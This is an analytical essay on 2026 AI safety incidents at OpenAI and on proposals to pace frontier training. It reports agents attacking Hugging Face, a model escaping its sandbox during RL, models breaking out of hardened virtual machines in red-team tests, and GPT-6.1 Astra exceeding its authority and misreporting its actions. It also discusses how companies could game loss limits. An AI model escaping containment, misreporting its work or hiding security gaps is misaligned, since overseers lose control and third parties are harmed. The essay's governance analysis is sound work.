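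Kahn concludes that OpenAI's improvements after the July attack were insufficient. That seems right, though the second incident was far less serious. In July, hundreds of agents had attacked a company. This time, one agent asked a chatbot some questions, and OpenAI's own monitor noticed quickly. The full extent of the September problem is less certain, because Transluce, an independent research organization, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn wrote.

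### Safety cases before training

On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for frontier RL runs. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors the run. To train the model to behave, for instance, staff use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and adjusts its behaviour to them.

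A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

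Some rules apply during training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run must pause automatically. If staff learn of a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan for pausing every run it affects. After a serious incident, OpenAI promises to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

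The dissent report is a good idea, because the people who want a run to start will have trouble finding the flaws in their own argument. The individual vetoes help too, since one worried executive does not have to persuade the rest. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The rule on unanswered alerts also depends on a working automatic stop, and OpenAI's had failed eight days earlier.

### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

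The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) summarizes the report. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have done more complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authority and whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to catch. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according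 to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The decision is unusual because OpenAI based it on the model's conduct rather than its capability. At the start of the month OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but its successor lost some of that progress. Good behaviour in one version is therefore weak evidence that the next will behave well, even when the same company trains both within a few months. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

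### Training resumes offline

OpenAI ended the second pause on October 1. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes how the company had moved model training to an offline environment with several layers of isolation, so that no single failure would let a model out. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack these defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

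Using models as attackers makes sense because they can try far more approaches than a human team. But it also means that OpenAI relies on models to help contain other models, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. A model could deliberately not report a gap it found, so OpenAI would need human reviewers or models from another developer to guard against this.

On November 18 OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that at the research stage the system stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. In September the equivalent had taken two and a half hours. A target like this is more useful than a general promise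 of oversight because an auditor can test whether it is met.

### What triggered the holds

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Until |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks later |
| Largest planned RL run | The attack and Astra's early cyber results | August 28 |
| Astra work below the new security standard | A Critical rating that OpenAI could not rule out | Case by case |
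| Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Escape on September 20 | October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of alignment tests | Cancelled |

OpenAI took each of these precautions in response to an incident or a test result, not because training had reached a certain amount of compute. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune, but in September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its defences.

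OpenAI resumed smaller training runs first to test whether the new safeguards worked, and held back its largest run. If that hold began with the first pause in late July, it lasted about five weeks.

Using size in this way was sensible because a longer RL run takes the model further from anything the company has tested and gives rare behaviour more chances to occur. If a model tries to leave its sandbox once in every million attempts at a task, a run with 100,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one escape attempt, while a run with 10 million would include about ten. A small run can therefore finish without trouble and still provide little evidence about how a large one will go.

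On September 1, after the large run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so it was not deciding strictly by size. It had given priority to safety research when moving work to secure computers, and it may also have preferred to restart a run that would produce future versions of Astra before more speculative experiments.

OpenAI has not published the compute of its largest run, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have set a record. A trigger based on pretraining loss would not have flagged the run, because the danger came from RL and the model's access to tools. The legal thresholds would not have stopped it either, since they mostly lead to disclosure.

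### The argument that release is too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that companies and evaluators relied too heavily on tests just before release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public as soon as it exists. Somebody might steal its weights or misuse it from inside the company, or the model might pursue goals that its developer did not intend. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to be more open about their unreleased models.

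Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from April 2025, focuses on companies that use their best models to do AI research. Each model could help build a stronger one, and capability could rise quickly without outsiders noticing. A company might also gain a dangerous amount of economic or political power this way. Apollo proposed that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and why, watch for scheming, and share some information about internal use with governments.

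The attack on Hugging Face resembles METR's last scenario, in which a model pursues unintended goals. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no pre-release check would have applied to it. Sol had gone through federal evaluation before its public launch, but this did not help once OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. The September escape happened during training, before there was a finished model to evaluate.

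There is less evidence for Apollo's concern about runaway research. None of these incidents involved a model secretly improving its successor. But OpenAI named rapid progress in its internal research as one reason it needed stronger safeguards in August.

Checks during development cannot simply copy those for release. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, and testers sometimes have to remove its safeguards to learn what it can do. A company that required models to meet release standards at that stage could not train or test them. During research, companies therefore have to rely mainly on containment and monitoring, with formal reviews at the few points where the risk changes sharply, such as the start of a very large run or the first wide use by staff. OpenAI's November plan has roughly this structure.

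The main drawback of these precautions is that they slow the developer's research. In July, some of the harm from going without them fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This is a strong reason for outside rules on internal testing, and the European Commission's reported investigations may show whether existing law covers such testing.

### Who judges the evidence

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies even more to training. OpenAI alone decided that Astra was Critical, that its safeguards were sufficient and that the large run could restart, and it reached the last two conclusions within four days of each other.

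OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, to assess what its models had done in July and to publish their findings. It also promised to let government agencies and safety organizations test Astra. But it did not give any of these outside organizations the power to keep a run on hold.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni make a related complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed them the week before they wrote. Wang had helped lead the safety case program, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. They argue that safety staff must be able to disagree openly and work closely with outside experts, and that abrupt dismissals have left their former colleagues afraid to do either. Their letter gives one side of a dispute. But if the dismissals have had that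 effect, it is a serious problem for the new safety cases, since a dissent report is of little use if its writer fears for their job.

Korbak had also been investigating why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's investigators read that reasoning, so they become less effective as it gets harder to monitor, although the first-stage detectors use the model's internal activity instead.

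Another criticism is that the pauses were short. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a two-week pause gives up growth of about 13 percent and a five-week hold about 36 percent, which a leading company can absorb. But length is a poor measure of what a pause achieves. The September pause could end only after OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and then attacked the system again to look for others. A longer pause without such a condition might have achieved less. The better criticism of the first pause is that OpenAI resumed training with a gap still open in its network restrictions and an automatic stop that would fail when needed.

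Lawsuits over AI companies' testing and frontier development followed. Unlike an invited reviewer, a court can order a company to hand over internal records. But courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, and they decide who is liable, not whether the next run is safe to start.

OpenAI has asked for more outside control. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments. On September 9, between its two pauses, OpenAI said it would press for international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if those standards held back the progress of its own models.

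## Proposals to limit training by pretraining loss (November–December 2026)

When OpenAI called for standards on when development should slow or stop, others in the industry were already asking for a coordinated slowdown, which they called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes an open letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing.

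In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. Amodei had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

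On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as the metric for such a slowdown and published OpenAI's figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

### The argument that abilities come from prediction

Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor. If a model assigns a token probability p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. OpenAI's test code would take 1.43 bits per token at GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99, and 1.10 bits, or 23 percent less, at a loss of 0.76.

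Pachocki thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, loss can track general intelligence even when AI systems do much of the research, whereas a count of training operations does not account for the better methods those systems find.

The table combines figures from Pachocki's essay with losses and capability scores from Kaplan's reply. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the essay's figures, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives those from the reply. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

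| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% | |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | |

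Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to predict unspecified "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, a model would typically assign a probability of one half to the correct next token in OpenAI's code.

The table supports only part of the argument. Reasoning models were the main surprise of 2024, and OpenAI's came with almost no improvement in loss. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the argument better, but RL also contributes to mathematical ability, and these figures don't separate its contribution from pretraining's.

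No one knew in advance that a loss of 0.76 would matter for mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues also recognized their turning point only in hindsight. Pachocki's range is therefore a reasonable guess about when to be careful, but it doesn't help testers decide what to look for.

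### The fall in loss since February 2026

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. The company had used its code in the same way to forecast GPT-4's loss. Because the code is private, a model can't do well by memorizing it from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes, quotes OpenAI staff calling their codebase the best held-out test they had and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

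Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

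At the newer rate of 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in roughly five to six months, leaving little time to prepare. The same drop would take about three years at the old rate.

These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The steeper line depends on the few models OpenAI has released since February. METR plotted them by release date, so if OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training them, progress would look faster than it was. OpenAI admits the test set is small. Toby Ord, whose work on inference compute appears above, suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

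One of Ord's worries is that developers now train their models on more code, which would lower loss on code by more than it improves the models in general. Ivanov tested something close to this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring the loss of 19 models with published weights on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the study's main finding. This gives some reassurance about using code to measure loss, though none of the 19 models was OpenAI's.

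I think the acceleration is probably real, because a fall this large on the same text is hard to explain as noise. The factor of seven is much less certain, and a few more models could change it considerably.

### What developers would agree to

Pachocki asked developers for shared standards for testing models in the new range. He also asked them to commit to a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to a concrete achievement that would let them go past it. Davidmanheim quotes his example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

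Further limits would follow the first. Pachocki did not give a number for any of them, and three OpenAI employees quickly said the company was not making a specific proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and connected it to the standards promised in the White House Accord.

A company would know when to stop a pretraining run, because it can forecast and measure the loss. But it could train a model to just above the limit and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked.

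The condition for going further is the vaguest part. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether developers have met the condition. If the companies judge it themselves, the one that most wants to continue will push for a lenient interpretation.

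Pachocki admitted that pretraining losses are hard to compare between companies, don't show which dangers to test for, and miss progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go. The significance of a given fall depends on that minimum. If 0.50 of the loss on OpenAI's code comes from inherent unpredictability, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27 percent of the avoidable loss. If the unpredictable part is 0.60, the same fall removes 44 percent.

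### Comparing losses between companies

Loss is usually an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. The program that does this is called a tokenizer. To compare two models, one can convert their losses to a common unit:

loss per token = loss per byte × bytes per token

A byte is roughly one character of English text or code. Suppose two companies have models that predict the same text equally well, with a loss of 0.25 nats per byte (the nat is the unit when loss is calculated with natural logarithms). The first company's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 3.

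| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Reported loss per token | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Loss per byte at a limit of 0.80 per token | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The second company would already be in breach of a limit of 0.80 per token, while the first could keep improving its model until its loss per byte fell by another fifth. The first company could also make its progress look even smaller by switching to longer tokens.

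According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right about the arithmetic, since a limit of 0.20 per byte would treat both companies alike. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

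A similar problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer made longer tokens, the figures would hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. This change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

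Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder than choosing the unit. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, which the other can't see. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a single test set for all companies. The test set would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it or train its model to do badly on it.

### Kaplan's reply

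Jared Kaplan responded for Anthropic on December 4, welcoming OpenAI's figures and publishing Anthropic's in return, four days after Mowshowitz had called on the company to do so. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in limiting training by pretraining loss. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

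Second, a company can change a model's measured loss through the way it trains the model or formats the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model built never to write the letter Z would have infinite loss, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite.

A company could also evade a loss limit more subtly by training its model to give a probability of one in a billion to tokens that make up 1 percent of the test text. Each of those tokens would have a loss of 20.7, and together they would add about 0.21 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90, roughly GPT-4's level, and a little extra training might restore its full ability.

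An auditor could catch this by examining the loss on each kind of token, reading the training code, or briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden ability. Other cases would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which would also affect the loss. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Another advantage is that measuring loss only requires the model to predict ordinary text, which gives it little evidence that it is undergoing a safety test.

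The third drawback Kaplan lists is the most serious. If companies are not allowed to lower their pretraining loss, they will put more effort into RL, which could be more dangerous because a model may learn to earn its rewards by cheating or by going beyond its instructions. OpenAI's September escape happened during an RL run. Lorica adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

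According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to replace loss with measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is. But most of them require a model to test, and the ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to measure because a model that is good at it may also be good at hiding it. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

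### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have done more than additional compute to improve models in recent years. This helps explain how Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

A rule forbidding any training run above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have barely slowed Anthropic in 2026. The disclosure also shows a weakness in the state laws. California's law covers a company that trains even one model above its threshold, but requires a transparency report only for models that cross it. It may not require a report for a Claude model that was the most capable in the world when Anthropic released it. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, though Kaplan did not say how many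 took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute still matters. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. A developer may run many experiments to find a method that makes one training run efficient, and a limit on the final run does not cover those experiments. This is a good argument for limiting a company's total research compute instead.

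### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate this from the same 19 reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its loss after pretraining, adjusted for its tokenizer.

Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast as overall progress (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this ratio also holds for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

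The real effect would probably be smaller. The developers in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining, but under a limit they would move people and chips to RL. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points on a similar index in about a year with almost no change in loss. That included the one-time gain from learning to train reasoning models, so it may not be repeatable. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

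They also worry about an overhang, like the stockpile of chips that critics of the 2023 pause letter feared. Companies under a loss limit would keep discovering better methods without using them in a large training run. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If methods kept improving at the 2026 pace, companies could reach a loss of about 0.54 soon after a one-year limit at 0.70 ended. Regulators could reduce the jump by lowering the limit gradually.

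Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal, even a simple version in which companies stop lowering their loss for a few months. They argue that an incomplete rule can be improved once it exists, and that an overhang is harmful only if the damage from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. I find this persuasive as long as companies treat the first limit as a beginning. The limit would be worse than nothing if governments took it as a reason not to regulate RL.

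### Limiting what compute is used for

Larsen and Lifland prefer a different method, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would let companies keep all their chips but limit the share they use to make models more capable. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor would check these disclosures.

They illustrate the idea with an invented company.

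| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A small part of the work for customers also counts toward the limit, because the company trains on the results. This brings the total for capability research to 66 percent before the change and 20 percent after it.

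Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway period of AI-driven progress by a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning expected for the industry, 15 percent of the larger total will equal the original amount of research compute after about a year. The percentage therefore has to fall over time to keep slowing companies down.

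The scheme has a practical advantage over a loss limit, because companies could earn money with the chips they took away from research. It also covers pretraining, RL and small experiments.

The proposal depends on difficult bookkeeping. On its website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company records every job's chip-hours, along with details such as the user, the kind of chip, the model and the data. Somebody then has to decide which jobs count as capability research, which can be hard because a method for training models to follow instructions, for example, could make them both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company limited to using 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent.

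### Waiting periods and a full stop

Another way to slow recursive self-improvement, which Amodei proposed on November 30, is to delay the use of each new model in AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

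Anthropic immediately adopted a short version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

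Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

The numbers support the complaint about length. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. These figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. However, Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and two weeks is enough to find a serious problem like the ones OpenAI's monitors caught within minutes.

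Davidmanheim also favours stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules. A stop is simple to define and avoids disputes about tokenizers or categories of research. Amodei rejects it as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Whether a stop is justified therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks developers are to make the next few generations safe, which cannot be determined by measuring loss or compute.

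### Comparing the proposals

The table includes a limit on the compute of each training run, since existing laws already measure it.

| Proposal | What it measures | When it applies | How a company could get around it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit per run | Training operations | Before training | Better methods, distillation | Cloud companies, auditors |
| Loss limit | Prediction of unseen text | Before and during pretraining | Raise the loss on purpose, rely on RL | Auditors with access to the weights and training code |
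| Kaplan's measures | Capability, evasion of monitoring, speed-up of research | Once there is a model to test | Weak tests, poor elicitation | Outside evaluators with full access to the model |
| Limit on research compute | Chip-hours by purpose | Continuously | Mislabel jobs, use unreported chips | Auditors with access to computing records |
| Waiting period | Days since training ended | Before use in AI research | Call the model unfinished or a minor update | Evaluators working inside the company |
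| Full stop | Whether anyone is training | Immediately | Train in secret or abroad | Governments inspecting data centres |

Under all of these proposals except the full stop, a company could keep every model it reports within the limit and break the limit with one it trains on unreported chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that audited records of compute use should come first, whichever limit people choose later. The records should also come before waiting periods, even though those don't mention compute, because the auditor has to know what every copy of the new model is doing. I think Lifland is right about the order, because the records would be worth having even if nobody agreed on a limit.

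The proposals are also more compatible than the debate between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Besides a compute limit or a stop, only a loss limit can prevent a company from pretraining a much stronger model. A limit on research compute would restrain the shift to RL that Kaplan fears, and a waiting period would give testers time with each finished model.

Embedded evaluators would help with nearly every row. Amodei wants them to have the same access as employees and to examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

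Most of these proposals come from the companies they would bind, or rely on those companies to comply voluntarily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the industry should not police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A shared limit can benefit the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than these companies to set the limit, though it doesn't make a limit a bad idea.

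Companies may need a government's help to coordinate. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without it, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic can each publish a loss curve on their own, but a competition authority would want to examine a binding agreement not to train better models.
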